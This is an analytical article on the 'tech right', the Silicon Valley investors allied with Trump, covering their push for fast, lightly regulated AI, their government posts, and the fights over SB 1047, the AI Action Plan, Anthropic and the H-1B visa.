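# The Tech Right: Silicon Valley's Alliance with Trump for Faster AI

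## Who the tech right are and how they joined Trump

The tech right is a group of American technology investors and founders who backed Donald Trump in or before the 2024 presidential election and want fast development of artificial intelligence under light regulation. The label is loose, and the people it describes disagree on many issues, including tariffs, immigration and at times Trump himself. On AI, most of them hold some form of accelerationism, the view that companies should develop the technology as fast as possible because delay does more harm than good. Since January 2025, several of them have held government posts or advised the president directly.

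Most of the main figures are venture capitalists, who raise money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy families and invest it in start-ups. Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the browser company Netscape, and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, usually shortened to a16z, which managed $43 billion in 2024, according to an essay that year in The New York Review of Books. David Sacks is a partner at the venture firm Craft Ventures and a host of the podcast *All-In*. Peter Thiel cofounded the payments company PayPal, the data company Palantir and the venture firm Founders Fund. Elon Musk mainly builds companies. He runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI developer xAI. The wider group includes Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir cofounder, and Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes autonomous defense systems.

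Few of them supported Trump at first. In 2016 Thiel spoke for him at the Republican convention, while Andreessen and Sacks supported Hillary Clinton, as Mathews reported in *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump* (2024). Both Clinton supporters had backed the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012. Thiel later cooled on Trump, telling *The Atlantic* in 2023 that the first administration had been "crazier" and "more dangerous" than he expected. By the summer of 2024 he had given nothing to the new campaign. His influence that year came through JD Vance, whom he had helped into venture capital and whose 2022 Senate race he had supported with $15 million.

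Writers usually trace the movement's ideas to four sources. Thiel has argued since about 2011 that progress outside computing stalled around the 1970s and that regulation and timidity are largely to blame, a view that easily leads to impatience with rules for AI. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who began blogging in 2007 as Mencius Moldbug, wrote the main texts of neoreaction, the doctrine that democracy has failed and that a chief executive with a monarch's powers should run the state like a company. Balaji Srinivasan, a former a16z partner, proposed in *The Network State* (2022) that online communities buy land and seek recognition as new countries. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known voice is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos and treats the growth of intelligence and energy use as a good in itself. Some links between these thinkers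 and the movement are documented. Founders Fund and a16z both invested in Yarvin's start-up Tlon, Vance cited Yarvin by name in a 2021 podcast interview, and Andreessen listed Verdon's pseudonym among the "patron saints" of his 2023 manifesto. The larger claim that Yarvin's program guides the Trump administration is an allegation based mostly on resemblance, and the investments in Tlon are weak evidence that the investors share his politics.

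### The turn of 2024

In June 2024 Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home. A seat cost $300,000, and the event raised $12 million. Chamath Palihapitiya, another *All-In* host, sat next to Trump and asked the guests who should be his running mate, and they agreed on Vance. In 2016 Palihapitiya had said he would "absolutely" throw someone off his board for donating to Trump. Two weeks after the fundraiser, Trump appeared on *All-In*.

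On July 13 a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed him within the hour. Musk, Thiel and Sacks had all lobbied for Vance, and Trump then chose him as his running mate. On July 16 Andreessen and Horowitz released a ninety-minute podcast to explain to partners, friends and family why they too were backing Trump. The next day Sacks posted "Come on in, the water's warm" with a list of seventeen supporters.

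The podcast is the fullest explanation anyone in the group gave, and AI was only one of its three reasons. Andreessen called another, a tax proposed in President Biden's budget, "the final straw." Households worth more than $100 million would have paid a minimum tax of 25 percent on their income, including unrealized gains, meaning the rise in value of assets they had not sold. According to Fortune's report on the podcast, he reasoned that a founder's wealth is almost all stock in a private company, so when a funding round raises the valuation, the founder owes cash on a gain that exists only on paper and has to sell part of the company to pay. If that happened every year, he argued, nobody sensible would start a company and venture capital "just ends." His argument omits an option in the Treasury's description of the proposal. People whose wealth was mostly in assets without a ready market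 could leave those assets out of the yearly calculation and pay a deferral charge when they sold them. The New York Review of Books also said the tax had no chance of passing Congress.

The complaint about crypto was better founded. Gary Gensler, Biden's chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, treated most digital currencies as securities and enforced that view through lawsuits. Andreessen and Horowitz, who had invested heavily in the industry, described this as lawmaking by prosecution. They did not mention, as Fortune pointed out, that the scrutiny followed the collapse of the exchange FTX and the fraud of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

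The AI complaint concerned an executive order that Biden had signed in October 2023. Most of it told federal agencies to write guidelines, conduct studies and set up task forces. It mainly required companies to share information with the government about the largest models, including safety test results. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time, so it would have affected few start-ups at first. Andreessen worried that later rules would be so expensive to follow that only Microsoft or Google could afford them. He said this would create "an OPEC of AI" and that "Little Tech," his firm's name for start-ups, would die.

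Andreessen also said that he and Horowitz had warned Biden officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than regulating its particular uses, would lead to restrictions on mathematics. According to Andreessen, who said he was quoting "verbatim," an official replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to any area of math it saw as "leading in a bad direction." The official is unnamed, and Fortune's report includes no reply from the White House. The historical claim is roughly right, because American law since 1946 has treated information on nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created. But Biden's order gave nobody the power to classify mathematics. Andreessen may well have heard something like this, but that wouldn't show that the administration planned to do it.

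The New York Review of Books offers a less flattering explanation, based on the economics of venture capital. American venture funds raised $173 billion in 2022, then 60 percent less in 2023. Interest rates had risen, few start-ups were going public, and Biden's antitrust officials were discouraging the acquisitions that let investors cash out. Generative AI helped less than it might have, because it needs so much computing power that start-ups became junior partners of the tech giants. A Trump government also offered the prospect of defense and border contracts for companies such as Palantir and Anduril. The two explanations are compatible, since investors can sincerely believe that a policy that hurts their returns also hurts the country. Andreessen and Horowitz said outright that the future of their business was at stake.

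Silicon Valley as a whole did not change sides. Santa Clara County, which covers much of the Valley, had given Biden more than 72 percent of its vote in 2020. The Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings gave $7 million to a committee supporting Kamala Harris, and Sequoia Capital, one of a16z's main rivals, declined to take a position as a firm. Even Horowitz told his staff in October 2024 that he and his wife would donate to Harris, an old friend.

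### Podcasts as a way into government

The movement's investors own its media, so the host, the guest and the subject of the conversation may all have money in the same companies, which is unusual for political outlets. *All-In* is the main example. Its four hosts, Sacks, Palihapitiya, David Friedberg and the moderator Jason Calacanis, run it as their own business and hold an annual summit. Basu described a network that "feeds ideas and talent directly into the White House" in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026), and much of that description is accurate. Sacks went from host to fundraiser to official, and has said that he never expected to enter government until Trump came on the show. Brad Gerstner, a frequent stand-in host, helped conceive Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children.

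When a former Anthropic researcher's warnings about AI spread through Washington in September 2026, the hosts of *All-In* spent much of an episode calling the alarm an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, interrupted his interview at the *All-In* summit to take a call from Trump, who told the cheering audience that fears of AI catastrophe were a "hoax." But Calacanis, one of the hosts, often criticizes Trump on Iran and inflation. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

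Two smaller outlets have even closer ties to the venture firms. Erik Torenberg started *Moment of Zen*, a podcast he hosted with the writer Antonio García Martínez and the entrepreneur Dan Romero, on his own network, Turpentine. In a long interview on the podcast in 2023, Srinivasan urged technologists to take political control of San Francisco. In 2025 a16z bought Turpentine and made Torenberg a partner. *Pirate Wires*, a newsletter that grew into a small media company, is tied to Thiel through its founder and editor, Mike Solana, who is also chief marketing officer of Founders Fund. Both outlets spread the movement's arguments among people who already work in technology, but their reach into government is much harder to document than that of *All-In*.

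### Offices and policies in 2025

Trump named Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" on December 5, 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, 2024). Sacks served as a special government employee, a part-time status that let him keep working in the private sector while in office. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z investor, became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Michael Kratsios, a Thiel protégé, took over the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He had been technology adviser in Trump's first term and then a manager at Scale AI, which supplies AI to the military. Scott Kupor, a16z's first employee, became director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. Musk ran the cost-cutting effort known as DOGE until May 2025.

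Trump nominated Brian Quintenz, a16z's head of crypto policy, to lead the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, but withdrew the nomination after objections from the Winklevoss twins, crypto investors and early Trump backers.

Policy followed quickly. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, removing the duty to report safety tests, and commissioned a replacement strategy that same week. Sacks and Krishnan spent six months on it. The result, the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, runs to 28 pages and more than 90 recommendations, and Goldman, in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), described its launch as a live podcast: Sacks and his cohosts sat on white chairs in a Washington auditorium and interviewed Vance, Kratsios and Huang, among others. Sacks divided the plan into three parts, which cover innovation, infrastructure, and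 diplomacy and security. Its main provisions would

- loosen federal and state rules that the administration sees as holding back AI,
- speed the construction of data centers and expand the power supply for them,
- promote exports of American AI technology to approved countries while limiting China's access,
- require that the language models the government uses be free of what the plan calls ideological bias, on subjects such as diversity and climate change.

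The plan also endorsed openly released models, which start-ups can build on cheaply. It kept some safety work, calling for research into how models work inside and government testing of frontier models, the most capable of their time, for national security risks. The plan was more supportive of precautions than the rhetoric at its launch, though almost all of these measures were recommendations that did not bind any company.

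Trump did the tech right other favors outside the plan. He signed a law that created a legal framework for dollar-backed cryptocurrencies, and in December 2025 he issued an order against state AI laws. He also approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China, which seems to conflict with the plan's language about limiting Chinese access.

### Sacks leaves, and an outsider gets the czar's job

Special government employees may work only 130 days in any twelve months. On March 26, 2026, Sacks said he had reached the limit and was stepping down, Nandita Bose of Reuters reported. He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which recommends policy but cannot make it. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names Sacks and Kratsios as co-chairs and lists thirteen initial members, including Andreessen and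 Friedberg. Fortune (2026) noted that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were not on the list. Sacks kept his access to the president. That spring, the White House drew up a 90-day review of new frontier models, and Trump weakened it after Sacks and industry leaders objected.

The AI czar's post stayed empty until October 2026. In September Trump had announced an "AI Force" and said he would soon fill the job. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) described officials and executives competing for it, and Palihapitiya was being mentioned as a candidate. On October 4 Trump passed over all the investors and put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence and a former federal prosecutor, in charge of what he now called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton did not come from the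 accelerationist camp. At his confirmation hearing he had called AI "not only an opportunity but a threat," though he has rejected a pause in development (Lotz and Curi, *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

Clayton "effectively becomes the administration's AI czar," according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). His task force has 120 days to report, until around the start of February 2027. The tech right kept a place on it through Kupor and Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

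The task force's importance is uncertain because the official it reported to has left. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, starting around the time Sacks left, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. On November 6 Trump replaced her with Stephen Miller, the architect of his immigration policy, as LAist's *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff* (2026) reported.

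### Big Tech makes its own peace

The largest companies joined Trump later. Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had not campaigned for him. After he won, Google, Meta, Amazon and, personally, OpenAI's Sam Altman each gave $1 million to his inauguration, where Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had prominent places. The day after the inauguration, Altman stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. Early in the term, Trump still threatened to break up Meta and restricted exports of AI chips. By the start of 2026, however, the biggest firms were getting almost everything they wanted, according to The Star's *Big Tech gets what it wants*, an article first published in *The New York Times*. Google, Meta and Amazon gave money for Trump's rebuilding of the East Wing, and with OpenAI, Apple, Nvidia and Oracle they announced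 a combined $1.4 trillion of spending on American data centers and factories. The companies seem to have been accommodating Trump rather than adopting his views, since his support or hostility could greatly affect their businesses.

Their arrival made Little Tech harder to defend as a category. In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz had presented Trump as the start-ups' candidate against a government that they said was handing AI to a cartel. Looser rules and support for open models do help start-ups. But the companies that can afford data centers gain the most from quick permits to build them, and Nvidia gains the most from chip exports. The interests of start-ups and large companies had never been entirely opposed. A venture capitalist can get rich by backing the company that replaces Google or by selling a company to Google, and The New York Review of Books observed that Andreessen attacked Biden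 both for favoring the giants and for stopping them from buying start-ups. Andreessen now sits on the science council with Google's cofounder Sergey Brin, the heads of Nvidia and AMD, two leaders of Oracle, and Zuckerberg, whose company's board he joined in 2008.

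## The tech right's case for fast, lightly regulated AI

The tech right has made most of its case for fast AI in writing, mostly published by a16z. The case starts with Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He credits human intelligence with nearly every gain in living standards since subsistence farming. AI can augment that intelligence, so he expects it to improve medicine, science and wages, and he calls spreading it "a moral obligation."

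He then goes through five fears about AI and accepts only one. He calls the idea that AI will kill everyone a "category error," arguing that AI is code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asks what evidence could prove the fear wrong, which is a fair question because many early warnings included no test or threshold. The toaster comparison is weaker, because software can do unintended damage without being alive. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who published hostile margin notes on the essay, pointed out that chatbots were already inventing court decisions, which nobody had designed them to do.

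Andreessen attributes the fear of mass unemployment to the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. He argues that machines lower prices, people spend the savings on other things, and that spending creates new jobs. Past automation supports him on total employment, but the people who lose jobs may not be the ones who get the new ones. He also expects little trouble from inequality, because the owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to everybody. He dismisses worries about hate speech and misinformation as a pretext for censorship.

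He accepts one fear, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He answers that the law already forbids the bad things they might do, and that defenders can use AI too. He thinks banning the technology would be futile because it consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn, and because enforcing a ban would take a world government watching every computer.

Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that moving fast is a duty. He claims that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that technology is the only option left because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited. He also argues that people will die if AI is slowed, because it could prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes and pandemics. He calls those preventable deaths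 "a form of murder." His list of enemies includes "existential risk," "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, which he blames for stopping civilian nuclear power. His point about delay is serious, because people do die when a treatment arrives five years late. But Andreessen doesn't estimate how many deaths delay would cause, and he can leave out the deaths that haste might cause only because he has already dismissed that danger.

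### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen uses a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983 to explain why so many people, including heads of AI companies, would ask for regulation if the dangers are mostly imaginary. Baptists supported Prohibition because they sincerely thought alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling alcohol illegally. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who truly believe in catastrophe ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if rules kept out start-ups and free models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and he cites the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law, after which the largest banks grew larger. On a podcast that Fortune (2023) reported on, he said big companies want "a government-protected cartel" that only firms with "fleets of lawyers"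 can join.

This is the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules for their own benefit, and it supports most of the tech right's later arguments. Andreessen extends it to paid safety researchers and ethicists, who he thinks are often bootleggers too. Jacobs followed one of the essay's links for this claim and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. He also noted that Andreessen never applies this reasoning to himself, although Andreessen gets richer if AI companies grow without restrictions. The theory helps predict who will lobby for a rule, but it can't settle whether the rule is needed, and Andreessen concedes that the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

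### The Little Tech program

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned the argument into a political platform on July 5, 2024, in *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They wrote that large companies start small and then use regulation to "pull the rope ladder up behind them." They promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party, and backed Trump eleven days later.

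The economic argument behind the platform is that compliance takes a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. Some costs of obeying a law, such as hiring a lawyer, writing a safety policy or paying an auditor, are much the same for both. If these came to $2 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on compliance, while a company with $100 billion would spend 0.002 percent. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, added that some start-ups have no lawyer on staff. The reasoning is sound, but it matters only if the law applies to small companies.

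This leads a16z to make three demands. The first is to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues observe that no law dictates how to build a computer, but using one to commit fraud is a crime. The second is to protect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, because a start-up can build on one without paying for the original training. The third is a single national standard for AI models. A large company can adapt its product to many state laws, but a16z warns in its paper on the roles of Congress and the states that a start-up would have to pull engineers off its product to do so.

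a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from late 2025, sets out the details. Congress would regulate model development, and the states would keep their laws on fraud, civil rights, consumer protection and children's safety. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. Developers of powerful base models would have to publish a short list of facts, including who built the model, when it came out, what period its training data cover and which languages it supports. The list doesn't include the results of safety tests. But the roadmap does suggest that a federal office test models for their usefulness in biological or nuclear attacks and for "the ability to evade human control." That is a long way from the toaster, though a16z wants the findings to guide policy and does not propose that the office license anything.

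### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was a practical test of the compliance argument. The state senate passed it 32–1 that May. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, report safety incidents and test for "critical harm," which included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued violators. The bill would also have set up a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers, according to a press release from the California State Senate.

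The fight over SB 1047 was bitter, and Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is." a16z warned in an open letter that the bill would stifle open-source AI. On the firm's podcast about the bill, the partner Anjney Midha argued that any fixed computing threshold soon goes out of date. The host claimed that the bill's parameters would have made the Apple Macintosh G4 a national security threat, confusing the bill with the American export controls that caught the G4 in 1999. At about a billion operations a second, the G4 would need some three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Midha's general point is better, since computing gets cheaper and a threshold based on operations alone would cover more developers each year.

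Wiener replied that the thresholds spared start-ups. Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* that he was adding the $100 million condition to make this clearer. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he accused the two firms of misrepresenting the bill to founders.

The firm answered that few start-ups train a model from scratch. Most fine-tune a large existing model, training it further on their own data, and the early text left it unclear whether they had to count the original developer's costs as their own. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, later showed how difficult the accounting can be, using a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000,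 while all the research behind the model cost the two companies about $1 billion. The model could therefore fall far below or far above the threshold, depending on which costs a regulator counts.

Wiener addressed the main part of this objection with an amendment in August 2024. A company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would have no duties under the bill, and the original developer would remain responsible. a16z could still make a weaker but reasonable argument that Meta might stop giving Llama away if it had to answer for what strangers did with it, and start-ups would then lose the model. Nobody knows whether Meta would have done so. But the claim that the final bill would bury ordinary start-ups in paperwork was wrong.

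Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, for reasons that only partly overlapped with a16z's. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. But he also warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous, which is an argument for covering more companies.

Appenzeller and Perault proposed using revenue as the threshold, because a company with large sales can afford lawyers. They said the $100 billion threshold in a Texas proposal would probably separate start-ups from giants. In 2025 that threshold would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable models, and a16z has invested in OpenAI. When California set a $500 million revenue threshold in a 2025 disclosure law, a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* objected that one young company had reached that annual rate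 in about 15 months. A safety law with a threshold high enough to exempt every fast-growing start-up would do little good, because it will also exempt some of the leading developers.

### The race with China and American Dynamism

The last of the six risks in Andreessen's June 2023 essay, and in his view the greatest, was that China would win. He argued that the Chinese government sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and plans to export it. He took his remedy from Ronald Reagan's line on the Cold War, "We win, they lose," and wanted American AI to dominate even inside China. In the manifesto, he argued that economic, cultural and military power all flow from technology. By this reasoning, any domestic rule that delays AI also helps a rival.

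For a16z this is also a business. Its American Dynamism practice, started in 2022, invests in companies that serve the national interest, including defense, aerospace and manufacturing firms. The firm raised $600 million for the practice in 2024 and almost twice as much in January 2026. Both a16z and Thiel's Founders Fund are investors in Anduril. Andreessen and Horowitz complain that the Pentagon's buying rules favor old contractors over new companies, and they want start-ups to rebuild the military supply base around autonomous systems. Andreessen made the wider case for American leadership in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), a conversation at the practice's annual summit.

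Open models are part of the same argument. a16z reports in its paper on American leadership in open-source AI that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and it fears that whoever supplies the world's basic models will also set their norms. Ramaswamy and colleagues read the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 as a warning about what happens when a country neglects competitiveness. But R1 is weak evidence against regulation. The United States had no binding limits on model development when R1 came out, so such limits can't be why DeepSeek caught up.

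### "Woke AI" and the order on federal purchases

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen compared AI guardrails to social media moderation. He argued that once a company agrees to block a few terrible things, governments and activists demand that it block more. He also argued that AI matters more than social media because it may become "the control layer for everything." Musk had a similar complaint that spring. He objected to "training A.I. to be woke" and was considering a rival chatbot called TruthGPT, according to Fortune's report on Andreessen's essay (2023).

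In February 2024 Google gave the critics an example when its Gemini model, asked for pictures of historical figures, produced Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms and American founders who weren't white. Within days Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to exclude requests where a range made no sense. The critics were right that Google had built a social preference into the product and that this preference had overridden the facts.

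On July 23, 2025, the day he released the AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means its developer has not deliberately built partisan judgments into it, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Contracts must make the vendor pay for removing a model that breaks the terms. Guidance from the White House budget office that December let vendors comply largely by handing over documentation.

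Critics object that this is the government pressure on speech that Andreessen warned about. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged AI companies to resist, arguing that the order gave them a financial reason to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration. Its defenders reply that any buyer may specify what it wants and that the order leaves private sales alone. That would be a good answer if the order were neutral, but the only ideology it singles out is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Because companies often sell the government much the same model as everyone else, a condition on federal contracts can also change what the public gets. Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X. The week after Grok's posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up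 to $200 million.

### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks applied the bootlegger argument to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, had published an essay describing his fear of the systems his company builds. He compared himself to a child who turns on the light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

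He and his allies often present Anthropic as part of a network tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety work. Anthropic does have ties to the movement. Its early investors included the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to effective altruism, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom Andreessen named in 2023 as a patron of what he called the AI risk "cult." But not everyone who worries about AI belongs to this network. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

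Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement a week after Sacks's post. He wrote that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He said the company preferred a single federal standard and had backed California's 2025 disclosure law only because Congress had not acted, and that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also pointed out that Anthropic had praised much of Trump's AI Action Plan and had given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. The exemption is his best evidence against Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was harming start-ups, because it spares small companies. The law may still give Anthropic an advantage over other large companies, because it already published much of what the law requires and some of its competitors did not.

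Trump joined the dispute in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and his warnings set off new calls for regulation. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reported that Trump spent Monday, September 14, posting that AI risk was a hoax and asking why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated. Andreessen's theory of the bootleggers is one answer. Basu (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster"*, described the posts as making the dispute starkly personal, and Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, expected them to put Trump at odds with both industry leaders and Congress.

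Sacks took Trump's side and suggested that Coxon's departure had been "orchestrated," according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Even if someone did plan the resignation for effect, Coxon's warnings could still be true. Andreessen had at least allowed that the Baptists might be right and still be useful to the bootleggers, while the word "hoax" implies that none of the people raising the alarm are sincere.

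### Musk and Thiel

Musk shares the group's dislike of "woke" models but not its confidence about safety. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he founded xAI the same year. In August 2024, weeks after endorsing Trump, he publicly supported SB 1047. He called the decision "a tough call" and said he had supported AI regulation for more than twenty years. He has repeatedly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and in February 2025 he gave the higher figure on Joe Rogan's podcast. That December he told the podcaster Katie Miller that he would slow AI down if he could, but that it was advancing whether he liked it or not. He uses this argument to justify building AI himself, and any other developer could do the same. Despite Musk's support for SB 1047, xAI sued California at the end of 2025 over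 a law that requires developers to describe their training data.

Thiel is less excited about AI than most of his allies. In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he guessed that it would matter about as much as the internet did, and he wanted it mainly because he saw so little progress anywhere else. His larger fear is a world government that would end both science and freedom. In four private lectures in San Francisco that September and October, recordings of which reached the press, he argued that a modern Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about the end of the world, and that people frightened of nuclear war, climate change or AI would accept a world government that promised "peace and safety." He named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the type of person he meant. Yudkowsky, whose research institute Thiel once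 helped to fund, thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and wants an international treaty to stop its development. Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026.

Unlike Andreessen, whose case depends on the dangers being imaginary, Thiel accepts that technology could destroy the world. He argues that the political cure could be as bad. Yudkowsky's treaty would need intrusive enforcement, since he wants governments to track advanced chips and, as a last resort, bomb illegal data centers. But countries already inspect one another's nuclear facilities without having merged into a single state. Douthat raised a more awkward possibility, that the Antichrist might use the surveillance and military technology Thiel has funded. Thiel answered that he didn't think he was doing that.

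## The case against, from Trump's coalition and from outside

### The first break, over visas

The alliance between technologists and populists split publicly over immigration four weeks before Trump returned to office. On December 22, 2024, Trump named Krishnan his AI adviser. Laura Loomer, an activist popular with Trump's base, called the choice "deeply disturbing" because Krishnan had recently argued for removing the country caps on green cards. The caps limit applicants from any one country to about 7 percent of each year's employment-based green cards, so skilled workers from India, where Krishnan was born, can wait for decades. Sacks replied that Krishnan wanted to change how the cards were shared out and had not called for an unlimited number.

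The argument soon moved to the H-1B, a temporary visa for foreign graduates in skilled jobs. Companies compete for 85,000 new visas a year, and technology firms use the program most. Musk, who once held an H-1B, compared hiring abroad to recruiting for a sports team that wants to win, and promised to "go to war" for the program. Vivek Ramaswamy, who was preparing to run DOGE with him, blamed an American culture that had "venerated mediocrity over excellence." Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the *War Room* podcast, called the program a scam to replace Americans with cheaper workers.

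Some evidence supported Bannon. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, found in 2020 that employers filled about 60 percent of H-1B jobs at wages below the local median for the occupation. Visa holders who lose their jobs also have only 60 days to find another sponsor, which makes it hard to bargain for a raise. Within days Musk conceded that the program was "broken" and suggested a higher minimum salary and a yearly charge.

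Trump sided with Musk at first. He told the *New York Post* that the H-1B was "a great program" and that he had used it many times, although his properties have mostly used visas for seasonal workers. In September 2025 he gave the populists much of what they wanted by imposing a $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers outside the country, initially for one year. A flat fee is hardest on small companies, which is also a16z's complaint about regulation. Two months later he told the Fox News host Laura Ingraham that America lacked certain talents and had to bring them in.

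### Workers, children and self-government

The national populists, the wing of Trump's coalition that puts workers, families and borders ahead of business, argue that fast AI will make a few companies rich and leave everyone else with less work and less say. Bannon told *The New York Times* that the "tech bros" were "leading the White House down the road to perdition," as quoted in AlterNet's *'Tech bros out of control'*. In September 2026 he and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders spoke at a Washington conference. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, hosted it, according to Digital Journal's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026).

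The two men disagree on the remedy. Sanders wants Congress to act, while Bannon thinks legislation would take too long and wants Trump to use his executive powers (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Bannon's plan depends on changing the mind of Trump, who had just written in a post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

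Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri acted on this complaint in the fall of 2025. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed bills to ban AI companions for minors and to require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to federal testing before release. His concern for children has a solid basis. That August, Reuters had published internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage only after Reuters asked about it.

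Mike Davis, a lawyer who has advised Trump, demanded that any federal AI law protect children, communities, creators and conservatives. His dispute with Sacks peaked in November 2025 over a plan to override state AI laws, according to AlterNet's *'Going to fight like hell'* (2026), a summary of a CNN report. Sacks answered Davis's list point by point the next month. He said a federal standard would leave general child-safety laws in place and not force any town to accept a data center, that copyright was already a federal matter, and that the worst threat of censorship came from Democratic states. His reply met some of the objections but not the one about self-government, since a state that wanted stricter rules for AI models still could not have them.

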